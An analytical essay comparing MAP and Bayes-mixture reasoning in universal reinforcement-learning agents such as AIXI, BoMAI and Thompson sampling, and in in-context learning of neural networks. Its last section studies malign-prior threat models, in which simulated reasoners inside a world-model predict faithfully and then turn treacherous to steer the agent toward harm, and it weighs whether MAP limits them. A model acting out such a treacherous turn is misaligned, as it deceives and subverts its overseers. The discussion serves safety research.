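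The longer the agent has left, the more a test is worth. If the unknown arm pays with probability p and T steps remain, trying it is worthwhile when

p > 1 / (T + 1)

With ten steps left, trying the arm is worthwhile if p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The MAP agent tries it only if p exceeds one half, so when p is between 9% and 50%, it skips a test that would raise its expected reward under its own posterior.

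A MAP agent can consider the plan "try the unknown arm, and stay with it if it gives a reward". But under its world-model the arm never gives a reward, so the second half of the plan has probability zero and the first half wastes a step. Information about which hypothesis is true has no value to the agent, because it plans as if its chosen hypothesis were certain. It can still value information about something that is random in its world-model, such as the face of a hidden card.

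A test can be worth paying for even if it has no value under any single hypothesis. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind the left door with probability 0.6 and behind the right door with probability 0.4. The agent may open only one door, but for a fee of 0.1 it can look behind them first. Each hypothesis specifies where the prize is, so an agent that assumes either one is true never pays the fee. The MAP agent therefore opens the left door, with an expected payoff of 0.6, while the Bayes-optimal agent looks first and gets the prize minus the fee, or 0.9.

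MAP agents do test hypotheses that are too optimistic. If the unknown arm had a 60% chance of paying, the MAP agent would pull it on the first step and find out whether its hypothesis was wrong. Its expected reward in this setting is 7.8, the same as the Bayes-optimal agent's.

### Beliefs that no action tests

After 1,000 steps on the known arm, the MAP agent has predicted every reward correctly. The posteriors are still 0.6 and 0.4, because both hypotheses assigned probability one to everything the agent saw. If the unknown arm gives rewards, the agent has still lost 500 units of reward by not choosing it. Its predictions converge on-policy (for the actions it takes) but not off-policy (for the actions it doesn't take).

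Hutter proved that the MAP estimate of a fixed policy's value converges to the true value, but he calls this result "weaker than it may appear". He explains that following the policy with the highest estimated reward is often a bad idea because that policy does not explore properly.

To choose well, an agent also has to estimate the value of policies it does not follow, and Hutter's result does not cover those estimates. In the two-arm example, the agent correctly estimates that always pulling the known arm yields 0.5 per step, but it estimates that always pulling the unknown arm yields zero and has no data to test that estimate.

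Hutter also gives a reason to accept the approximation anyway. If every hypothesis is a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, then the MAP hypothesis is one too, and standard planning methods can handle it. He calls the Bayes mixture of such processes "a nightmare to deal with".

The mixture does not converge off-policy either. Leike and Hutter state that AIXI learns the value of its own actions but generally not of actions it does not take. Unlike the MAP estimate, however, the mixture still includes uncertainty about those actions. If the known arm's reward dropped to 0.3, a Bayes-optimal agent would try the other arm even with one step left, because it expects a reward of 0.4 from it. The MAP agent would keep choosing the known arm as long as its reward was above zero.

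### Bayes-optimal agents also stop exploring

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of its class, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Hutter once conjectured that AIXI had a weak form of this property, in which the shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. Orseau refuted the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. The main idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, gives a version of the theorem in which AIXI's value in some computable environment eventually stays exactly one half below the optimum, on a scale where the largest possible value is 1.

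In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) construct a small example of an agent that explores early and then stops. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives no reward before some unknown step i and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that B never gives a reward, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The probability that B gives a reward from the beginning is therefore 1/4. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and they scale the totals so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

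Always choosing A is worth 0.5. Trying B at step 0, and staying with it only if it pays, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the Bayes-optimal agent must explore early in its lifetime. Now suppose it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will ever pay is down to 1/103, and a plan that includes another test is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

The agent never tries B again, so it will not find out if B starts to give rewards at step 1,000. The same calculation rules out further tests after a failure as early as step 9.

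A MAP agent with this prior does not explore even at the start. Its most probable hypothesis is that B never gives a reward, so it chooses A forever and gets 0.5, although there was a one-in-four chance that B would give rewards from the first step. The two agents differ in their first few steps, and after that both may stay wrong about B indefinitely.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as implicitly settling the trade-off between exploring and earning reward, since it takes only the exploratory actions it expects to be useful and stops exploring once it is certain enough. Stopping then is the right choice on average over the prior. How much an agent explores "all depends on its prior", according to a comment in the forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

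Aslanides tested a very bad prior in a simulated maze. His agent assigned a high probability to neighboring squares being traps, with a penalty of 5 per step forever, while waiting carried a penalty of 1 per step. It stayed in its corner for the whole run, although the maze contained no traps. The agent planned with its whole mixture of hypotheses, but a MAP agent would also have stayed put, because its most probable hypothesis would have included the traps.

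Forcing an agent to explore more can also endanger it. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with the strong form of asymptotic optimality has to try everything again and again. Unless the environment offers nearly maximal rewards forever, the agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or lose every real opportunity to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. Leike and Hutter similarly object that BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added bursts of exploration, has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

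### Experiments with an MDL agent

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran several of these agents in small mazes. The standard maze was a 10 by 10 grid of tiles with a single hidden reward dispenser. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step onto an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. On the dispenser, it received 100 with probability θ, usually 0.75. It could sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls.

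The agents knew the layout and the value of θ but not the location of the dispenser. The model class had one hypothesis for each tile, 100 in all. Exact planning was infeasible, so the agents sampled 600 possible futures per decision and looked six steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

Their MDL agent plans with the hypothesis that gives the shortest description. A constant λ sets how much the data count relative to the complexity of the hypothesis, and λ = 1 gives the MAP rule. The 100 hypotheses are equally complex as programs, so they ranked the tiles row by row from the top left corner, where the agent starts, and used the rank as the measure of complexity.

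In a maze with θ = 1, the MDL agent earned significantly more than a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior. The two agents had different priors, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of using MAP instead of the mixture. The MDL agent's ranking favoured tiles near the start, and according to Aslanides's thesis the true hypothesis was one of the simplest. The uniform prior gave a lot of weight to tiles deep in the maze, so the Bayesian agent often went there before it finished checking the nearby ones. Aslanides says that a Bayesian agent with a simplicity prior would combine the strengths of both.

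The six-step horizon also limited the Bayesian agent. As the agent ruled out tiles, the remaining candidates became sparse, which made planning hard with such a short horizon. It even did worse with θ = 1 than with θ = 0.75, although a reliable dispenser should be easier to find. An exactly Bayes-optimal agent would not have had this problem.

The choice of hypotheses also let the MDL agent avoid the difficulty that the MAP agent had with the unknown arm. Every hypothesis places a dispenser somewhere, and 100 units of reward are well worth the walk, so whichever hypothesis the MDL agent adopts, its best plan is to go to that location and check. The agent explores systematically because each of its false beliefs is optimistic.

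Aslanides also tested an MDL agent in a maze with a random dispenser, and the agent failed. It keeps its hypothesis until it makes an observation that has probability zero under that hypothesis. With θ = 0.75, a step on the supposed dispenser goes unrewarded with probability 0.25, so unrewarded steps can never refute the hypothesis, and the agent has no reason to leave. An agent that followed the MAP rule would leave soon, because four unrewarded steps in a row have probability 1/256 if the dispenser is there and probability 1 if it is elsewhere.

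The Bayesian agents sometimes stopped exploring too soon as well. Aslanides and colleagues show one in a 20 by 20 maze with several dispensers, where it also had to learn the layout. It explored much of the maze, then settled at a poor dispenser without ever finding the best one.

### Drawing the hypothesis at random

Thompson sampling also plans with one hypothesis at a time, but it draws the hypothesis at random from the posterior. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, study a version for general environments:

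1. Draw a world-model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for that world-model for one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover all but a small fraction ε of the discounted future.
3. Update the posterior and draw again, with a smaller ε as time goes on.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is about 460 steps.

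In the two-arm example, an agent that draws afresh at every step has a 40% chance of trying the unknown arm each time, until it has done so once. Over ten steps its expected reward is about 6.4. The three ways of planning compare as follows on the earlier examples:

| Expected reward | MAP | Thompson sampling | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, one choice | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Unknown arm, ten steps | 5.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
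| Two doors, with the option to look | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Thompson sampling recovers most of the loss in the two-arm example because it sometimes acts on the less probable hypothesis. But it never looks behind the doors, because looking would be a waste if any one of the hypotheses were known to be true. Leike and colleagues report a more general form of this weakness, which Lattimore and Szepesvári pointed out in 2017. In some problems the most efficient way to learn is to take an action that is clearly not the best one, and Thompson sampling is very unlikely to take it.

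Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that for every environment in a countable class, the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best achievable one goes to zero. The intuition, as Cohen and colleagues explain, is that the posterior of the true world-model never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing that model and learning what the model's best policy yields. If a false world-model predicts even more reward, the agent eventually draws that one too, tests the prediction and refutes it. A MAP agent has no such guarantee, because a true hypothesis with a posterior of 0.4 can rank second forever.

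The second result concerns regret, the reward an agent has lost by not following the best policy from the start. Under some conditions on the discounting, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to zero. This requires the environment to be recoverable, which means that an agent can make up for earlier mistakes and loses less reward in doing so as time goes on. Leike and colleagues note that this assumption is very strong under ordinary geometric discounting, because recovery has to get ever faster while the agent's horizon stays the same length.

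*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) contains the full proofs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds an example in which the gap goes to zero on average but not with probability 1, because the agent has to repeat a test that loses reward infinitely often. Thompson sampling also does not produce accurate off-policy predictions in general, since the agent has no reason to investigate parts of the environment that it already knows to be unrewarding.

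These theorems do not constrain how an agent acts early in its lifetime. Leike and colleagues point out that asymptotic optimality does not depend on any finite initial stretch, so an asymptotically optimal agent can be "arbitrarily lazy". An agent caught in a trap also counts as optimal, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

Thompson sampling can also explore far too much. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* compares it with the Bayes-optimal policy in a problem with n arms. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.99, exactly one of 100 others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and loses 0.01 per step, or 1 over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. A MAP agent does the same, because whichever hypothesis it picks predicts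 a reward of 1 from some arm, so it tries the arms one after another to gain 0.01 per step.

In the maze experiments, the Thompson sampling agent did clearly worse than the Bayesian agent. It did not find the dispenser within the first 50 steps in any of Aslanides's 50 runs. It picked a tile and waited there for a whole planning horizon, although four steps without reward are enough to be more than 99% sure that a tile is empty. If it picked a tile beyond its horizon, it did nothing useful.

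Planning with one hypothesis reduced computation by a factor equal to the number of hypotheses, which was 100 in the standard maze. The gap between the two agents narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave each of them 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, instead of the same number of samples. A MAP agent saves as much computation in planning, so a fair comparison with the mixture also depends on whether computation is scarce.

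### Why BoMAI's early episodes look different

BoMAI plans with its MAP world-model, but it is more likely to hand an episode to its human mentor when the expected information gain is higher. Because there is a lot to learn early on, the mentor earns most of the early rewards, which therefore hardly reflect the MAP agent's failures to hedge and explore.

Suppose each episode consists of ten steps with the two arms, and BoMAI knows that the mentor always tries the unknown arm first and then stays with the better one. With the exploration constant η set to 1, the mentor takes over with probability 0.67 in each episode until BoMAI learns which arm is better. This takes about one and a half episodes on average, after which BoMAI no longer needs the mentor.

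If BoMAI instead knows that the mentor never touches the unknown arm, it expects to learn nothing from him. It pulls the known arm in every episode and earns 5 each time. A Bayes-optimal agent would expect to earn 6.7 in the first episode and could earn 10 in every later one. This is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' theorem that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as its mentor, since the mentor also earns 5.

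BoMAI's short horizon is one reason it explores little, and this would remain true if it planned with the mixture. It gives no value to information that raises reward only in a later episode. If each episode lasted one step, a version that planned with the mixture would also choose the known arm, for an expected reward of 0.5 instead of 0.4. The mentor makes up for both the short horizon and the reliance on one hypothesis, to the extent that he tries the right things.

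When BoMAI acts for itself, it keeps the same world-model for the whole episode. Suppose its MAP hypothesis, with posterior 0.6, is that the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 at each step, but the arm actually gives none. Under that hypothesis, every unrewarded pull is bad luck, so BoMAI keeps pulling the arm and earns nothing in that episode. An agent that updated its choice of hypothesis at each step would switch arms after one pull and earn 4.5. BoMAI corrects the mistake only when the next episode begins.

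The mentor gives no protection against world-models that are optimistic about actions he never takes. Suppose his usual action earns 0.9 per episode, and each of 999 false hypotheses predicts a reward of 1 for a different action that he avoids. All the hypotheses make the same predictions about what happens when he acts, so the expected information gain is zero and BoMAI never calls on him. If all 999 have more prior weight than the truth, BoMAI will try one of these actions per episode for 999 episodes, each time earning less than predicted. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern only the limit. Mentee, a later mentor-guided agent from Cohen and colleagues' paper on exploration, plans with the full mixture of hypotheses and would weight each of these predictions by its probability.

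## When the most probable hypothesis is itself a mixture

Many of MAP's failures happen because it has to pick one specific hypothesis when several are about equally probable. But anything that assigns a probability to every string is a hypothesis, including the Bayes mixture. If the class contains the mixture, MAP can pick it, and the MAP and Bayesian forecasts are then identical.

### How probable a specific hypothesis has to be

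Take a class whose prior weights sum to one and add its Bayes mixture as one more hypothesis, with weight e. To make room, multiply every other weight by 1 − e. MAP then compares these scores:

mixture: e · Bayes(x)

specific hypothesis Q: (1 − e) · w(Q) · Q(x) = (1 − e) · w(Q | x) · Bayes(x)

The last step is Bayes' rule, with w(Q | x) standing for Q's posterior in the original class. Bayes(x) cancels, so MAP picks a specific hypothesis only if one of them satisfies

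w(Q | x) > e / (1 − e)

With e = 0.1 the threshold is 11%, and with e = 1/3 it is 50%. If e is 1/2 or more, no hypothesis can pass the threshold, so MAP always predicts with the mixture.

The addition doesn't change a full Bayesian's forecasts, because e · Bayes(x) + (1 − e) · Bayes(x) = Bayes(x). For the same reason, the added hypothesis keeps posterior e whatever the data. But the addition does limit how far MAP's forecast can be from the mixture's. The gap is still at most 1 − p, where p is the posterior of the specific hypothesis MAP picks, but MAP now picks a specific hypothesis only if p exceeds the threshold. The gap is therefore below 0.5 with e = 1/3 and below 0.19 with e = 0.45.

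This can help a lot, as in the example of 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses that fail one after another. When k of them survive, each has a posterior of 1/k. With e = 1/3, MAP predicts with the mixture until at most two survive. With two left the scores tie, and with one left MAP picks the true hypothesis. Static MAP's total squared error when ties break unluckily drops from 2,046 to about 2.8, and dynamic MAP's from 511.5 to about the same. The mixture's total is 1.3.

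The improvement holds for every class in which each hypothesis predicts one definite sequence. While MAP uses the mixture, it predicts the likelier symbol, so each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, as in full Bayesian prediction. MAP selects a specific hypothesis only if it holds at least half of the weight, so an error then also eliminates at least half. MAP therefore makes at most log₂(1/w) errors, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis in the original class. For 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, that is at most ten errors instead of 1,023.

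An agent also benefits if its MAP world-model is the mixture, because planning with that model is Bayes-optimal and includes the value of what the agent will learn. In the left-or-right example, with posteriors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, an agent with e = 1/3 would use the mixture and go right. In the two-arm example, the same agent would still not try the unknown arm, because the hypothesis that the arm never pays has a posterior of 0.6. It would try the arm only if e were above 3/8.

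None of this saves computation. Running the mixture means running all the hypotheses in it, and avoiding that was the reason for using MAP.

### Classes that already contain their mixture

Most classes do not contain their own mixture. For example, averaging a fair coin and a biased coin does not give a coin with a fixed probability of heads, because the average's forecast depends on the earlier tosses. But some classes are large enough to contain their mixture already. Poland and Hutter call a member U of a class a universal element if, for every other member Q, there is a constant c > 0 such that U(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for all strings x. The Bayes mixture meets this condition with c = w(Q), so it is a universal element whenever it is a member.

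The standard example comes from theories of universal prediction and is the class of all lower-semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower-semicomputable" means that a program can approximate each probability from below, getting ever closer without knowing how close it is. In a semimeasure, the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than one, which allows for programs that run forever without printing another symbol. A program can also approximate the mixture of the whole class from below, by adding up the estimates for more and more members. The mixture is therefore in the class, with weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest description. It follows at once that, for every string x,

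2⁻ᴷ · Bayes(x) ≤ Best(x) ≤ Bayes(x)

so the best MAP score equals the mixture's probability up to a constant factor.

How much this helps depends on K. If K were 20 bits, e would be about one in a million, and MAP would stop selecting the mixture as soon as any specific hypothesis had a posterior above that. Its forecasts could then differ from the mixture's almost as much as before. Poland and Hutter still give only their general bound on total squared error for this class, which is of order 1/w.

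Even the constant-factor result can fail when the class contains only computable hypotheses whose probabilities add up properly. The mixture of all of these lies outside the class. The best score is then, up to a constant factor, 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, because a standard coding method turns any such hypothesis into a program. For example, a hypothesis with a 50-bit description that gives the data a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ yields a program of about 250 bits that prints the data. Péter Gács proved in 1983 that this single-program score is not within a constant factor of the mixture over the larger class. Poland and Hutter leave open whether MAP falls short of the mixture of the same computable hypotheses, that mixture falls short of the larger one, or both.

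All these scores can be used interchangeably to define random sequences. Under a standard definition, a sequence is random relative to a computable source P if the universal mixture never gives its opening symbols more than some fixed multiple of the probability that P gives them. Poland and Hutter show that the same sequences count as random if the MAP score, over either class, replaces the mixture.

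### Cohen's objection to small machines

Cohen ran into this problem while choosing a prior for BoMAI. He considered replacing the Kolmogorov complexity of a machine's description with its plain length, which he explained in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* amounts to favouring Turing machines with few states. World-models that are "just universal Turing machines" would then dominate the prior, which he thought "defeats the purpose" of using MAP instead of a Bayes mixture.

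A universal machine runs whatever program it receives. If its input is a stream of random bits, it receives any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so its output follows a mixture over all programs that gives shorter ones more weight. A universal machine needs only a few states, so a prior that favors machines with few states would give this mixture a large weight e. A specific world-model would then need a high posterior to displace it as the most probable hypothesis.

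The objection counts against MAP as a way to save computation, but not against Cohen's claim that BoMAI approaches Bayes-optimal reasoning. An agent whose MAP world-model was a universal mixture would be closer to Bayes-optimal than one that committed to a specific world-model. Cohen nevertheless used a prior of this kind for a time in 2019. The 2021 prior also favours machines with few states, so the objection may apply to it too, although its memory penalty limits what a universal machine can compute during an episode.

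### One set of weights, many hypotheses

The distinction between a point estimate and a mixture is also less sharp for a trained neural network. Training produces a single setting of the network's weights, which is a point estimate, and the network predicts with that setting alone. But its predictions depend on its whole input, so one setting can implement a predictor that compares many hypotheses with the data in that input. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network adapts to its input while its weights stay fixed.

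Ordinary training rewards exactly this behaviour when the data come from many sources. Suppose that for each training sequence someone draws a source Q with probability w(Q), and then draws a string x from Q. Over the whole training set, x appears with probability Σ w(Q) · Q(x), which is Bayes(x). A predictor R has log loss −log₂ R(x) on that string. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, split its expected loss into two parts:

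Σ Bayes(x) · [−log₂ R(x)] = entropy of Bayes + KL(Bayes ‖ R)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy is the same for every predictor. The divergence is zero if R equals the mixture and positive otherwise, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayes mixture over the training sources.

Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%, and each training sequence consists of two tosses of a coin picked at random. After a first head, the probability of another head is 0.90 under the MAP coin and 0.82 under the mixture. The expected log loss on the second toss is 0.72 bits for a network that has learned to use the MAP coin and 0.68 bits for one that has learned to average the two coins' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Training can therefore still lower the first network's loss by moving its predictions towards those of the second.

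*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives the equivalent result for squared error. A predictor's expected error equals the Bayesian average's expected error plus the predictor's mean squared distance from that average.

### Tests against exact Bayesian predictors

The derivation assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether this happens. They used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks (repeated choices between two arms), all simple enough for the exact Bayes-optimal solution to be known. Each episode lasted 20 steps, with new parameters drawn from a fixed prior. For each task, they trained ten small LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and compared them with the exact solution over 500 episodes.

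The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. The early steps of an episode test this best, because MAP and the mixture differ most there. In one task, the data fall into three categories whose probabilities have a uniform prior. After one observation, the mixture gives the observed category a probability of 1/2, while the MAP estimate gives it 1. In the bandit tasks, where the optimal agent has to explore, the networks lost essentially no more reward than it did. A single set of weights had thus learned to account for the value of information, which an agent planning with one specific world-model cannot do.

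Mikulik and colleagues could also use a network's internal state to recover the summary of the data that the Bayesian solution uses, but they were less accurate when recovering the internal state from that summary. They suspect that the networks store superfluous details, such as the order of heads and tails.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses harder sources, in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact mixture for these sources. The researchers trained several network designs in three sizes on 256-bit sequences and tested them on 6,000 new ones. The largest Transformer matched the exact mixture and the largest LSTM came close, while smaller networks did worse. On 1,024-bit sequences, however, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. The derivation covers only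 strings of the lengths used in training, so this failure doesn't contradict it.

They also trained networks on the output of random programs, run on a small universal machine for up to 1,000 steps. In theory, unlimited training of this kind leads to the universal mixture. Nobody can compute that mixture, so they used a looser benchmark, the description length of the program that generated each sequence, after removing some useless instructions. Every network had a lower loss than that single program would give, as one would expect from a predictor that adds up many programs. This is weaker evidence than the match with context tree weighting, because the benchmark may be far from the optimum.

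It is less clear whether large language models average in the same way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models a language model's output as an average over concepts learned in training, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. The paper assumes averaging and does not test it against selection. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which Transformers average over the families of hypotheses they know or select among them. Averaging and selection give nearly the same forecasts when one hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability, so they are hard to tell apart in that case.

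Li and colleagues built an environment where selecting one hypothesis and averaging over all of them lead to different predictions. A learner sees labels for 16 ordered inputs, with 8% of the labels flipped at random. Usually the label changes once, at some threshold, but in some episodes it changes back at a higher input, so that the positive labels form an interval. In one history, a threshold fits everything except two labels at input 15, and input 16 has not come up. The exact posterior probability is 0.71 for an interval and 0.21 for an exception at input 15 alone. A learner that selected the interval would expect the label it predicts at input 16 with probability 0.92. A learner that averaged would give that label a probability of about 0.68, if the remaining explanations agree with the threshold about input 16.

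A general measure of this uses pairs of histories that are equally likely under every threshold but contain different amounts of evidence for an interval. A learner that has settled on thresholds makes the same prediction after both histories, so it scores 0. The score is 1 if the learner's prediction shifts between the two histories as much as the exact mixture's prediction does.

They applied such readings to small Transformers and to 14 checkpoints of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The language models' predictions responded to repeated failures of the threshold rule, but as one would expect from a learner that explains the failures within the threshold family. This behavior is closer to selecting one family than to averaging over both.

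The models' decisions lagged further behind than their predictions. Li and colleagues also let the models pay to use a predictor that includes intervals. Given only the history, the models made the same choice everywhere, even where paying was optimal and their predictions had already shifted. When the prompt stated the expected gain, three models that reasoned at length weighed it correctly against the price and the number of rounds left. Small Transformers trained only to maximise their score learned when to pay, but exact Bayesian predictors supplied their forecasts, so that experiment tested the networks' decisions and not their averaging.

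### Where the comparison with a Bayesian breaks down

A network that minimises log loss takes its prior from its training data, weighting each source in proportion to how often it appears. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that users therefore cannot directly control how strongly the network weighs prior assumptions against the evidence in its input. A low loss also does not make the network an approximation of the universal mixture. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that strong compression alone does not show that a network weights programs by their length. A network trained on ordinary text may be close to the mixture of its training sources and still give little or no weight to a simple rule that the text never follows.

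A network that is close to the mixture on average may also be far from it on a single source. Suppose a network's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits per sequence. Li and Teng prove that its total squared error, averaged over sources by their training weights, exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69 · η. But the excess on a single source with weight w can be of order η/w.

The proof uses rare openings. Suppose an opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture but always occurs under one particular deterministic source. Replacing the next 1,000 forecasts after that opening with fifty-fifty guesses raises the expected training loss by at most 0.001 bits, too little to notice. On that source, the guesses alone add up to a squared error of 500, whereas an exact mixture that gave the source a weight of one in a million would have a total squared error below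 13.8.

The limit for MAP contains the same factor 1/w, but here it is multiplied by η. An imperfectly trained mixture can therefore fail on rare sources much as MAP does, though training can reduce η. Developers can also give more weight to the sources that matter. If they devote a share λ of the training data to a neglected family, Li and Teng's limit on the average excess error for that family, relative to its own mixture, is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1%, the second term is only 0.1.

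A network trained on finite data may assign probability zero to a possible event that is absent from that data. Its expected log loss is then infinite, as it can be for static MAP.

Training on log loss is also often only the first stage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests Bayesian agents as a theoretical model for agents built on large pretrained networks, but notes that developers typically use the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the same weights to increase reward, so the argument from log loss no longer applies to the result. Mikulik and colleagues did find Bayes-optimal behaviour in their bandit agents, but they trained those agents on many tasks drawn from a known prior, each short enough to learn completely.

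## Whether a misleading hypothesis gains more influence under MAP or under a mixture

Participants in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* also worried about world-models that predict accurately for a long time and then err exactly when an error would make the agent do something harmful. The false hypotheses in the earlier examples, by contrast, are wrong by accident. Cohen argued that such a harmful world-model is less likely to influence an agent that uses MAP than one that uses a Bayes mixture. Christiano doubted that MAP helps.

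### Programs that simulate reasoners

The class of all computable world-models includes programs that have little to do with the room BoMAI sits in. One such program might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants could work out that an agent somewhere uses part of their universe as a source of predictions. They could then imitate the operator accurately until their program has a high posterior, and change the output to suit their own aims. People in the thread called these inhabitants "consequentialists" because they choose the output for its consequences.

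Wei Dai, a cryptographer, explained why a program like this could be short. He imagined a robot stranded on a planet without technology and asked for the shortest program that would get it to another star. A list of solutions to every problem along the way would be very long. A general intelligence with the goal of reaching another star might take far less code, because it could invent the solutions as it went. The same may be true of a program that has to predict a human being.

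Christiano made a similar point about description lengths. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to write down, and a fast approximation good enough to predict the operator takes N bits, where N is much larger. Simulated scientists need only about n bits to find the laws, and can then deduce the approximation. If the direct approximation takes 10,000 bits and the program with the scientists takes 2,000, the program with the scientists starts with 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times the prior weight. That ratio stays the same as long as both predict the data equally well.

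Cohen replied that a program in which reasoners run a prediction method while waiting to deceive someone must be slower than one that just runs the method, and his prior penalised slowness. He was 97% confident that including the reasoners would at least double the running time, and 75% confident that evolved life would slow a program down egregiously. He also thought that "do science" must have a shorter description than "do science, then turn treacherous". Christiano asked him for a concrete search method that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on speed or length. Cohen had none in mind, but he expected powerful methods, such as a good heuristic search, to have short descriptions.

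Wei Dai replied that the speed penalty must be mild if the true world-model is ever to win. Suppose the true model needs 10¹⁵ steps per episode and the designers want to penalize it by no more than 1,000 bits. The penalty can then be at most 10⁻¹² bits per step, so simulated reasoners who waste a billion steps lose only a thousandth of a bit, and program length would decide which model wins. Cohen estimated a one-in-five chance that simulated reasoners would dominate under his original prior at finite times. He called that very high and conceded the point.

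### First place or a share of the weight

Cohen's defence of MAP assumes that some misleading world-models will have substantial posterior weight. He bet that in a mixture, several of them together holding a tenth or even a fiftieth of the posterior could take over the world. Under MAP, he argued, only the world-model with the highest posterior is used, so the misleading ones cannot combine their weights.

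Whether this protects the agent depends on how the weight is distributed. Suppose the sound hypotheses all favour one action and the misleading ones all favour another:

| Posteriors | Agent using MAP | Agent using the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| One misleading hypothesis at 0.10, eighteen sound ones at 0.05 | follows the misleading one | follows it only if it predicts stakes over 9 times larger |
| Ten misleading hypotheses at 0.01, one sound one at 0.90 | ignores them | follows them only if they predict stakes over 9 times larger |
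| Two misleading hypotheses at 0.01, one sound one at 0.98 | ignores them | follows them only if they predict stakes over 49 times larger |

The misleading hypotheses have a total weight of 0.10 in both of the first two rows, yet they control the MAP agent completely in one and not at all in the other. The mixture treats the two cases alike. Its weakness is that a hypothesis with a small weight can prevail if it predicts large enough stakes. For example, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.02 and stakes of 100 contributes 2, which outweighs the 0.98 from a hypothesis with a weight of 0.98 and stakes of 1.

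BoMAI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so in an episode of 100 steps, a world-model can predict that one plan will earn at most 100 more than another. A misleading hypothesis with a fiftieth of the posterior can therefore reverse the sound hypotheses' ranking of two plans only if they predict a difference of less than about 2 units of reward. With a tenth of the posterior, it can overcome a difference of up to about 11. Cohen's bet is plausible for an agent with unbounded stakes. For BoMAI, it requires the sound hypotheses to predict nearly equal rewards for the two plans, which they may well do if a harmful message and a harmless one would please the operator about equally.

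Christiano did not see how MAP would help, because if the simplest program that fits most possible laws of physics contains goal-directed reasoners, MAP will select one of them. More generally, he suggested that MAP under a universal prior is much like drawing a hypothesis at random, since it selects whichever one happens to be slightly more compressible than the rest.

The random-draw argument does not by itself refute Cohen. Suppose misleading hypotheses hold 2% of the posterior and are otherwise like the sound ones. MAP then has about a 2% chance of choosing a misleading one. If 2% of the weight is enough to sway a mixture, as Cohen bet, the mixture is always misled and MAP is far safer. Otherwise the mixture is safer, because MAP still has its 2% risk. But the leading hypothesis changes as data arrive. If it changed 50 times, with an independent 2% risk each time, there would be a 64%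 chance that a misleading hypothesis led at least once.

If misleading hypotheses hold most of the posterior, neither method is safe. When they hold a smaller but still substantial share, MAP favours the side whose weight is concentrated in fewer hypotheses. The eighteen sound hypotheses in the table could all describe nearly the same physics, yet MAP would still choose a single misleading program that outweighed each of them. The reverse is just as possible, with one compact physical model outweighing each of thousands of misleading hypotheses that simulate different civilisations. Cohen and Christiano had different intuitions about which is more likely, and Cohen said he would not rely on his.

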